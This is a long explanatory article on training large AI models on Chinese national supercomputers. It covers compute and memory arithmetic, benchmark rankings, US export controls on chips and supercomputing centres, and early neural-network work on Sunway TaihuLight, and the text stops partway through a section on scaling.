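# Training large AI models on Chinese national supercomputers

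## What training a large model needs and what scientific supercomputers were built for

China's national supercomputing centres are state-backed facilities that run very large computers for universities, government departments and companies. They mainly run simulations, which are used to forecast weather, design aircraft, and study earthquakes and the behaviour of materials. The first centre, in Tianjin, was approved in 2009, and there are now others in Shenzhen, Changsha, Jinan, Guangzhou, Wuxi, Zhengzhou, Kunshan and Chengdu.

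Most of the large Chinese machines belong to one of three hardware families. Sunway computers, at Wuxi and Jinan, run on Chinese-designed processors with many small cores. Tianhe computers come from the National University of Defense Technology, and the early ones used Intel and Nvidia chips. Sugon, a company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, builds machines around accelerators, which are processors that do many arithmetic operations at once. LineShine, the newest machine in Shenzhen, has its own custom design. US export restrictions bar several of the centres from buying American chips, which is one reason so much of the hardware is domestic.

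Chinese usage distinguishes supercomputing (超算) from AI computing (智算). *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026), a People's Daily article on the Sugon 8000, describes supercomputing as high-precision computing for science and engineering, and AI computing as lower-precision computing that prioritises speed in training and running models. AI computing centres are separate sites with their own hardware. Researchers have nonetheless tried to train neural networks on the scientific machines since about 2017. How well this can work depends on how much the demands of training overlap with those of simulation, and they overlap only partly.

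### How training works and what it costs

A large language model consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Its parameters are the numbers in the matrices, and training adjusts them to make the model better at predicting text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which a batch of tokens goes through the layers in order and the model outputs a prediction of each next token. A loss function combines the errors into one number. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Finally, the optimiser step adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch.

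The arithmetic is easy to count. Passing one token through a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2 FLOP (a FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers). The backward pass needs two more matrix products of the same size, one for the gradient of the parameters and one for the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in turn. That adds 4 FLOP. An online textbook chapter, How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, derives from this the usual rule for a dense model, meaning one in which every token uses every parameter:

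C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, but this makes little difference for most runs. In a model with a width of about 8,000 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), attention takes as much compute as everything else only once each text sequence reaches about 64,000 tokens.

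Apertus, a Swiss open model, is a good example because it was trained on a scientific supercomputer. It has 70 billion parameters and used 15 trillion training tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% higher. Attention probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Number formats, peak speed and utilisation

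How long such a run takes depends on how fast the machine computes at the precision training needs. FP64, the 64-bit format, uses 1 bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits, which gives about 16 significant decimal digits. FP32 gives about seven and FP16 about three. BF16, also 16 bits long, has fewer digits than FP16 but covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32, so very large and very small values are less likely to overflow or underflow than in FP16.

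Scientists usually regard FP64 as the standard because it makes robust and accurate results relatively easy to get, according to the survey *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024). Machine learning, by contrast, gets the desired results with 32 bits and, increasingly, with fewer, as Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) note in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*. Training commonly uses mixed precision. The big matrix products run on 16-bit numbers, while running sums and a master copy of the parameters stay in FP32 because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits.

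Chip designers differ widely in how much silicon they give each format. The table below lists peak speeds in TFLOP/s (10^12 FLOP per second) from a comparison in *SGEMM-cube* (2025). The last column is calculated by dividing these speeds.

| Chip | FP16 | FP64 | FP16 speed ÷ FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 989 | 34 | 29 |
| Nvidia A100 SXM | 312 | 9.7 | 32 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 81 | 16 |
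| Sunway SW26010-Pro | 55.3 | 14.0 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | 256 | none listed | – |

The Sunway chip is a respectable FP64 processor, with about 40% of the H100's speed. At FP16 it has under 6%.

Peak speed is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Sustained speed is the speed a real program reaches, and utilisation is sustained speed as a share of peak at the same precision. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported 55.2% utilisation in training a model of 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common accelerators) at the Chinese company ByteDance, whose clusters are meant for training large models.

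*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, processed about 723 tokens per second on each of up to 4,096 Nvidia GPUs when training Apertus. Each token takes 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP, so each GPU sustained about 304 TFLOP/s. The GPUs in Alps belong to the same generation as the H100, which has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, so utilisation was about 31%. The comparison with ByteDance is loose because the models and software differed, but about 30% is a reasonable benchmark for a well-run scientific machine with good chips.

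EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* defines training compute as sustained throughput multiplied by time, so the expected training time is the total work divided by throughput. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, 4,096 GPUs would process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days. The actual training took roughly three months, partly because the early runs restarted often and their speed was erratic.

### Memory bandwidth

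Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, sets a second limit on speed, because an arithmetic unit can only work on numbers that have reached it. How much this slows a program depends on how many operations the program performs per byte it fetches. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP but involves only 3n² numbers. With n = 8,192 and 16-bit numbers, that is about 2,700 FLOP per byte. Multiplying two long FP64 vectors term by term and adding up the results, a common operation in simulation codes, takes one-eighth of a FLOP per byte.

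Training therefore leans on arithmetic and most simulation leans on memory. Coles and colleagues saw this directly on Alps: when they shifted electrical power from the GPUs' memory to their cores, training sped up. On the simulation side, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, profiled 47 workloads from eleven scientific applications and benchmarks and found that memory bandwidth was the main limit for most of them. They put the share of scientific computing that consists mainly of large, dense matrix products at under 10%. (They work for AMD, which sells chips for both markets.)

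Training still needs large, fast memory. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 140 GB at 16 bits each, and the gradients and optimiser state take several times that amount on top. The optimiser step and many small operations between the matrix products do little arithmetic per byte, so their speed depends on memory bandwidth. Modern accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor. On a chip with only ordinary DRAM, the arithmetic units can sit idle even during matrix products, unless programmers keep the data in the small memories on the chip.

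### Communication between processors

No single processor can train a large model in a useful time, so engineers divide the work. In data parallelism, each group of processors holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies compute different gradients and have to combine them before the optimiser step, or their weights would diverge. They do this with All-Reduce, an operation that sums the gradients from every copy and returns the total to each one. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients, each copy contributes 140 GB per step. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 890,000 steps at 16.8 million tokens per batch, the size Coles and colleagues used in their scaling tests.

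When a copy is too big for one processor, engineers also split the model. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different processors, and tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across processors. Tensor parallelism needs so much communication that Jiang and colleagues advise keeping it inside one node, a group of processors that share a chassis. The Apertus team did this, splitting matrices across the four GPUs in each node.

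Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models create a different kind of traffic. An MoE model replaces a layer's single feed-forward block, which holds most of the layer's parameters, with many parallel blocks called experts. A small gating network sends each token to a few of them, typically two. With two experts per token, a layer with 64 experts stores 32 times as many expert parameters as any one token uses. Training computation depends on the parameters each token uses, so N in the 6ND rule counts only those. A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computation went into training it.

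The experts are on different processors, so each MoE layer needs two All-to-All exchanges, in which every processor sends different data to every other. The first delivers tokens to their experts, and the second returns the results. This traffic crosses the whole network at once, so it is slow on machines whose distant nodes share low-bandwidth links.

A typical simulation puts less load on the network than training does. The programmer divides the atmosphere, or the air around a wing, into blocks of cells and gives one block to each processor. A cell's next state depends on the cells beside it, so processors exchange only the data at the surfaces of their blocks, mostly with a few neighbours. A block of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells has a billion cells, of which about six million, or 0.6%, are on its faces. Some simulations also use All-Reduce and All-to-All, and the better scientific machines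 have excellent networks, but designers could assume that most traffic would be local.

Adapting a scientific supercomputer to train large models is hard even with suitable chips. Coles and colleagues describe a "communication wall" on Alps, where thousands of small exchanges each incurred a fixed delay. Merging them into fewer, larger exchanges solved the problem. They also traced slowdowns to a fault in the network software and to other users' jobs on the shared file system, and node crashes to a bug in the operating system. These problems arose on Nvidia hardware running Nvidia's training software. A centre with a home-grown processor faces the same problems and also has to write much of the software.

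### Why the Linpack ranking is a poor guide to training speed

TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by their sustained speed at solving a dense system of linear equations. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* specifies that a machine must solve n equations in about ⅔n³ operations, all in FP64. The rules exclude programs that calculate at lower precision and refine the answer afterwards. TOP500 cautions that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance.

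Linpack's arithmetic is closer to that of training than to that of most simulation, because large matrix products dominate it. LineShine, first in the June 2026 TOP500 list, reached 2.198 EFLOP/s on Linpack (an EFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP per second), about 80% of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On HPCG, a benchmark closer to the memory-bound patterns of real simulation codes, it scored 0.022 EFLOP/s, which was the best result in the world but under 1% of its peak.

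Linpack rank is a poor guide to training speed because Linpack measures FP64 performance, while training mostly uses lower precision. Two hypothetical machines, one built from SW26010-Pro chips and the other from H100s, each with an FP64 peak of 1 EFLOP/s, would score about the same on Linpack if they used their hardware equally well. By the ratios in the table, their FP16 peaks would be roughly 4 and 29 EFLOP/s respectively. At the 31% utilisation of Alps, the H100 machine could train Apertus in about eight days and the Sunway machine in about two months. A cluster of Ascend 910A chips would not appear in the ranking at all, however well it trained models, because the chips have negligible FP64 performance.

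The gap is widening because AI buyers want low-precision speed. Świrydowicz and colleagues list 40 TFLOP/s of FP64 matrix speed for Nvidia's B200 but only 1.3 for the B300, which reaches 10,000 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia now relies on emulation, which combines many low-precision multiplications to produce FP64 results. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) defends this approach for scientific computing in general, while Świrydowicz and colleagues think it helps only codes with large, dense matrix multiplications. Either way, new AI chips would do badly on a benchmark that requires native FP64.

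A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, gives a better indication. It solves the same type of problem but does the bulk of the work in low precision, usually 16 bits, and then refines the solution to FP64 accuracy. The June 2026 results reorder the leaders:

| Machine | Linpack, FP64 (EFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (EFLOP/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2× |
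| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× |

LineShine is about a fifth faster than El Capitan on Linpack but less than half as fast on HPL-MxP, a mixed-precision benchmark. HPL-MxP solves equations and doesn't involve routing tokens to experts or reading training data, so it indicates a machine's speed at low-precision arithmetic more than its speed at training as a whole.

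Both rankings also include only machines their owners submit, and most large cloud companies do not submit their AI systems. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that LineShine would fall outside the top five if they did (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

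## What US export controls deny Chinese supercomputing centres and AI developers

The US keeps American chips out of Chinese supercomputing centres in two ways. A centre on the Entity List needs a licence for nearly everything American, including ordinary server processors. Separate controls apply to specific goods and uses, whoever the Chinese buyer is, and cover powerful AI chips, fast memory, chipmaking tools and parts for supercomputers. Most Chinese AI developers face only the separate controls, while a listed supercomputing centre faces both.

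The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States or originated there, and in many cases if a foreign factory made it with American technology. BIS can therefore restrict exports of chips made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea.

### Supercomputing organisations on the Entity List

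A committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It adds a name by majority vote but removes or changes one only by unanimous vote. Three official notices cover the main supercomputing organisations:

| In force from | Organisations listed | How BIS reviews licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT); national centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Case by case |
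| 24 June 2019 | Sugon; Higon; Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit (also called Hygon); Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Presumption of denial |
| 8 April 2021 | National centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; Tianjin Phytium; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; Sunway Microelectronics | Presumption of denial |

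The 2015 listing was about the Tianhe machines. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with American processors and boards, and the US government believed that the machines supported nuclear explosive activities. The government reviewed licence applications case by case, but Intel confirmed in April 2015 that the Commerce Department had refused its application to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for Chinese supercomputer projects. NUDT later replaced Tianhe-2's Intel accelerators with its own.

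Four years later BIS extended its restrictions to the other hardware families. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) describes Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers. A research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff owned the Jiangnan institute, which had designed the main chips of Sunway TaihuLight, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019). The same notice imposed a presumption of denial on licence applications for exports to NUDT, because the university had been buying goods under a second name and at four addresses missing from the list. The notice did not change the entries for the three Tianhe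 centres.

BIS listed the other three companies because of who owned them. Sugon was the majority owner of Higon, and Higon had stakes in the two Chengdu firms, one of which designed x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. Higon had set up two companies with AMD, so the listing threatened Sugon's best source of foreign chip technology. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) advised clients that the action barred most dealings with the listed companies, including joint research, and gave existing contracts no grace period. Only goods already on their way to China could still be delivered.

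The 2021 listing added four more national centres and the firms that design chips for Sunway and Tianhe computers. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputers vital to developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and promised to keep China from using American technology for such weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives as the legal basis that the seven had bought American goods for activities that supported the Chinese military or weapons programmes. None of the three notices cites AI as a reason or names the national centres in Kunshan and Chengdu.

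### The supercomputer end-use rule

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader set of controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. One part covers supercomputers anywhere in China, whether or not their owners are on the Entity List, so it also applies to centres such as Kunshan and Chengdu. Exporters need a licence for a wide range of products, software and technology if they know the items will be used, directly or indirectly, by such a supercomputer.

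US export controls define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 PFLOP/s in FP64, or at least 200 PFLOP/s in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2022). That volume, about 1,180 cubic metres, would hold 400 cabinets measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. The limit distinguishes a single dense machine from computers spread across a large site.

The definition applies regardless of what the machine computes. Fewer than 3,000 H100s reach 100 PFLOP/s in FP64 and fit easily within the definition's volume limit, so a medium-sized AI training cluster counts as a supercomputer. A cluster of chips with negligible FP64 performance can still qualify through its FP32 speed.

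### Limits on AI chips

The October 2022 rules also required a licence for individual chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts.

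Using the peak speeds given earlier, an A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The SW26010-Pro scores about 900 at either its FP16 or its FP64 speed. These thresholds would not stop an American company from selling a chip that weak to an unlisted Chinese AI developer.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to these chips by dropping the data-exchange condition, so that a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was enough by itself. To stop designers from avoiding the limit by splitting a powerful processor into several small ones, BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square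 millimetres. Chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more fall under the strictest control if their density reaches 5.92, and a second band covers somewhat weaker chips.

### Memory, foundries and chipmaking tools

The later rules focus on what Chinese designers need to make substitutes for the Nvidia chips they cannot buy. In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM sold as a separate component if its bandwidth exceeded 2 GB/s per square millimetre of memory, as every type then in production did. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all of the world's supply. The rule also covers the Korean companies because they use American technology.

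In January 2025 BIS issued a rule for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading foundry company, had made parts for a Chinese customer that later turned up in Huawei's AI processors. Under the rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip, broadly one made with a 16/14-nanometre process or better, is a restricted AI chip for data centres. It could overcome the presumption in a few ways, for example if the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and a trusted company packaged it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that BIS narrowed these options in November 2026, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is headquartered.

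Since October 2022, suppliers have needed a US licence to send chipmaking tools or parts that are subject to the EAR to Chinese plants making advanced logic chips, and American citizens have needed one to help run those plants. BIS extended the tool controls in 2023 and 2024. Japan and the Netherlands, home to several of the most important toolmakers, have their own controls. Some members of Congress consider these too loose, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a proposal to compel allies to match the American restrictions.

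### What a listed centre cannot obtain

To see the combined effect of these controls, suppose the national centre in Wuxi is planning a successor to Sunway TaihuLight.

The centre's simplest option would be to buy processors from Nvidia, AMD or Intel, but each company would need a licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. This applies to a cheap server processor as much as to an H100, because the Entity List covers every item subject to the EAR. A Chinese distributor would also need a licence to supply American chips it already had in stock, because the rules cover transfers within China. The centre could still use a front company, as NUDT's purchases under a second name suggest, but thousands of identical processors are harder to obtain quietly than a few.

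The centre could instead commission a Chinese design and have TSMC make it, but the foreign direct product rules restrict this. They extend US jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, which every leading foundry uses. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), another law firm's alert, notes that the October 2022 package added such rules for advanced chips, supercomputers and certain organisations on the Entity List. Those organisations include the centres in the table above and the companies that design Sunway and Phytium chips. TSMC would therefore need a licence even for a processor well below the AI chip thresholds.

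Another obstacle is the specialised software engineers use to lay out and test modern processors. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence are two of the three main suppliers. A listed chip designer cannot legally buy new licences or updates from them without US government approval, but it can keep using old copies or switch to Chinese programs. An unlisted Chinese designer does not face this blanket requirement, though BIS controls some programs for the most advanced transistors.

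The remaining option is a processor designed with whatever software is available and made in a Chinese factory. High-bandwidth memory from the three big suppliers is off limits, so the designers must find a Chinese source, use existing stocks or accept slower memory. The factory must use tools it already owns, Chinese tools and foreign tools it can still import. These limits affect both how many processors the centre can get and how fast each one is.

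### What the rules do not reach

Export controls do not disable existing computers, so a centre can train models on hardware it already has for as long as it can keep the machine running. Tianhe-2, for example, kept its Intel processors after 2015. Replacement parts from American suppliers would need a licence.

Published software also lies outside the EAR, so a listed centre can download PyTorch, the most widely used open-source framework for training neural networks. The difficulty is the engineering needed to make it work on an unfamiliar processor.

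Chips made in China are outside US jurisdiction if the factory uses no American technology. Most advanced Chinese factories do have American equipment, however, and the foreign direct product rules can make their chips subject to the EAR when the customer is a listed organisation or a supercomputer. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D processors risked breaking its rules for a similar reason. Such a warning can deter a bank or cloud company with business in the United States, but is unlikely to deter a Chinese state laboratory buying from a Chinese company that is itself on the Entity List. Washington can therefore restrict the inputs to Chinese chips, but it has little practical power over the finished chips inside China.

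### Licensing policy in December 2026

The biggest recent change for AI developers loosened the controls. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. It has the same computing power as the H100, more than three times the old limit, and its memory is larger and faster. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips are too powerful to qualify. The change does not help supercomputing centres on the Entity List, which imposes its own licence requirement.

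In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, after Beijing had also given its approval. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside mainland China. Chinese import policy has therefore also become a constraint.

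The quality of the American vetting is in dispute. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). According to a summary in Times of AI (*NYT*, 2026), The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing firm to assemble H200 servers, and that the firm had an empty office and links to the blacklisted investor Wise Road.

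While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was loosening its policy on H200 sales, it tightened the rules on renting access to chips. Chinese companies had long been able to use restricted chips in foreign data centres. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Exporters now also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia,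 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. At the speed the Swiss team reached on Alps, that many chips would take more than ten months to train Apertus. The rule therefore allows Chinese companies to run small experiments and use existing models abroad without a licence, but they will need one to train a leading model there.

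A separate rule on affiliates is on hold. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that in September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. The rule was in force for about six weeks before Washington suspended it in exchange for a pause in Chinese controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS has to name subsidiaries one at a time, as it did with Higon and its Chengdu affiliates in 2019. A new subsidiary of Sugon can therefore buy American goods that its parent cannot, provided that the goods are not restricted in their own right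 and do not end up with Sugon or in a supercomputer.

The US government does not appear to have taken any measure aimed specifically at LineShine. The national centre in Shenzhen has been on the Entity List since 2021. *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* (Popa, 2026) notes that the machine contains no Nvidia, AMD or Intel chips, so there is no American processor to withhold. *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, presents LineShine as proof that the restrictions have failed and even helped, by forcing Chinese engineers to develop their own designs. The restrictions did not stop the centre from building the fastest machine in the Linpack ranking, but whether Chinese-designed machines also defeat the controls on AI chips depends on how well they train models.

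## Neural networks on Sunway TaihuLight, 2017 to 2019

The first sustained effort to train neural networks on a Chinese-designed supercomputer was at the national centre in Wuxi. Its machine, Sunway TaihuLight, led the Linpack ranking from June 2016 to June 2018. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a system for scientific computing whose first programs simulated the climate, ocean waves and the behaviour of materials.

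Song, Liu and colleagues (2017) had already tried an older type of neural network on Sunway processors in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Deep Belief Networks on Sunway Cluster*. The main work came from Tsinghua University and the Wuxi centre. The centre was not yet on the Entity List, and *swDNN* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2017) gave a commercial reason for the work. Nvidia's GPUs seemed to be the only chips on the market fast enough for training, and the team wanted to know whether another processor could do the job.

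### The SW26010 processor

Each of TaihuLight's 40,960 nodes has one SW26010, a chip with 260 cores in four groups. In each group, one management core handles scheduling and communication, and 64 simpler computing cores in an 8 × 8 grid do nearly all the arithmetic. Each group has 8 GB of DDR3, an ordinary type of DRAM.

Each of the SW26010's 256 computing cores has a 64 KB scratchpad, for a total of 16 MB per chip. Programmers have to write instructions to move data in and out of the scratchpads, whereas the caches on most processors automatically keep recently used data close to the cores.

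The chip was also designed around FP64. Its vector instructions process four numbers at a time whether the numbers are 64 or 32 bits long, so FP32 has no higher peak speed than FP64, and the chip has no fast 16-bit arithmetic. In practice FP32 was slower than FP64, partly because the cores could exchange only 64-bit numbers directly and had to convert shorter ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues put the chip's FP32 speed at 60% of its FP64 speed in *Scaling the Training of Recurrent Neural Networks on Sunway TaihuLight Supercomputer* (2019).

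Memory bandwidth was the bigger problem. The chip has a peak of 3.06 TFLOP/s and its memory delivers about 136.5 GB/s, so:

3,060 ÷ 136.5 ≈ 22.4 FLOP per byte

To keep the SW26010's cores busy, a program has to do at least about 22 operations on each byte it fetches from memory, or about 180 per FP64 number. Rupp, in a blog post on TaihuLight, calculated a ratio of about 10 operations per byte for Nvidia's P100 and for Intel's server processors of the time. Lockwood (2016), in *An uninformed perspective on TaihuLight's design*, noted that other many-core chips had faster types of memory, while the SW26010 relied on four DDR3 controllers.

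The vector multiplication common in simulation codes performs only one-eighth of a FLOP per byte, so it runs at 17 GFLOP/s, or 0.6% of the chip's peak. Matrix multiplication uses the chip more efficiently as the matrices grow. In FP64, multiplying two n × n matrices takes n/12 FLOP per byte, so the matrices need at least 270 rows and columns to use the chip fully.

Image-recognition networks of the time consisted mainly of convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter, often 3 × 3 pixels, across an image with several channels. In the first layer the channels are the three colours, and in later layers they are features computed by the previous layer. Each output value is a weighted sum of the values under the filter in all input channels.

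With 128 input and 128 output channels, each position in the image takes 2 × 9 × 128 × 128 ≈ 295,000 FLOP and involves only 256 image values, or 2,048 bytes in FP64. That is about 144 FLOP per byte, far more than the chip needs, if each value is fetched only once. But each input value is used in nine overlapping patches and for 128 output channels, so a naive program would fetch it more than a thousand times.

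### How swDNN kept the cores busy

swDNN is a library of convolution routines for the SW26010. Fang and colleagues estimated that a program whose cores read directly from main memory would reach about 0.3% of the chip's peak speed. They used three main techniques to improve on this.

The first was blocking, in which the library cuts the images and filters into blocks that fit in the scratchpads and does as much work as possible on each block before replacing it. It moves data in long, contiguous pieces, because a core group can read only about 4 GB/s in pieces of 32 bytes but 32 GB/s in pieces of 4,096 bytes. While the cores work on one block, it loads the next one into a second buffer.

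The second technique was to share data between cores. One scratchpad is small, but the 64 in a group hold 4 MB between them, so the library gives each core a different 1/64 of the data. Buses along the rows and columns of the grid connect the cores' registers, the small stores that feed the arithmetic units. The convolution becomes a matrix product, which takes eight rounds:

1. The cores in one column send their pieces of the filter matrix along the rows.
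2. The cores in one row send their pieces of the image matrix along the columns.
3. Every core multiplies the two pieces it now has and adds the product to its part of the result.

A different row and column of cores send data in each round. No core has to fetch data from main memory if a neighbour already holds it, which cut the bandwidth the program needed by almost a factor of ten.

Finally, the team reordered the instructions by hand. A computing core can start an arithmetic instruction and a memory instruction in the same cycle, but Sunway's compiler made poor use of this. The reordering cut the innermost loop, which does 16 vector multiply-adds, from 26 cycles to 17.

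The convolutions ran at over 1.6 TFLOP/s in most tests, about 54% of peak. Across more than 100 configurations, they were 1.91 to 9.75 times as fast as Nvidia's library on a Tesla K40m, a GPU released in 2013.

That comparison favors the Sunway chip because both processors were calculating in FP64, where the K40m has a peak of only 1.43 TFLOP/s, compared with 4.29 in FP32, the usual format for training at the time. The technology news site The Next Platform found the emphasis on FP64 curious and pointed out that the K40 was already a weak baseline given Nvidia's newer Pascal GPUs. The team's later paper, *Optimizing convolutional neural networks on the sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2018), reports that swDNN was 3.6 times as fast as the K40m in FP64 but had only about half its speed in FP32.

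*Efficient Processing of Convolutional Neural Networks on SW26010* used a different method to raise the FP64 speed of convolutions further, to 2.4 TFLOP/s, or 81% of the chip's peak. However, FP64 offered little benefit for training.

### Training whole networks with swCaffe

A network also has layers that do little arithmetic, such as pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest or average value in each small tile. The team therefore adapted Caffe, a popular open-source training framework, and presented the result, swCaffe, in 2018. Fang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *swCaffe*, trained five well-known image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and compared one SW26010 with one K40m:

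| Network | K40m (images per second) | SW26010 (images per second) | SW26010 ÷ K40m |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.3 | 94.2 | 1.19 |
| VGG-16 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 0.45 |
| VGG-19 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 | 5.6 | 0.22 |
| GoogleNet | 66.1 | 15.0 | 0.23 |

The SW26010 outperformed the GPU only on AlexNet, mainly because the GPU system spent over 40% of its time copying images from the main processor's memory, whereas the Sunway cores read images directly.

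Memory bandwidth explains most of the other results. Each core group could read only about 28 GB/s in practice, which raised the required ratio to 26.5 FLOP per byte. Reaching that ratio in FP32 required matrices with about 160 rows and columns. Layers with few channels produce narrower matrices, and ResNet-50 and GoogleNet have many such layers. The first layer of VGG-16 has only three input channels, and its forward pass ran at 5 GFLOP/s on a core group with a peak of 742. A layer with 256 input and 256 output channels reached 416 GFLOP/s.

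VGG-16's convolutions take about 31 billion FLOP per image in the forward pass and, by the usual rule, twice that in the backward pass. At 6.2 images per second, the SW26010 therefore sustained about 0.57 TFLOP/s, or 19% of its peak, compared with the 54% that swDNN reached on convolutions alone.

### Scaling to a thousand nodes

swCaffe used data parallelism, so the nodes had to combine their gradients with All-Reduce after every step. TaihuLight's nodes are in supernodes of 256, which have full-speed connections inside them. The network between supernodes has only a quarter of the bandwidth it would need for every node to communicate at full speed.

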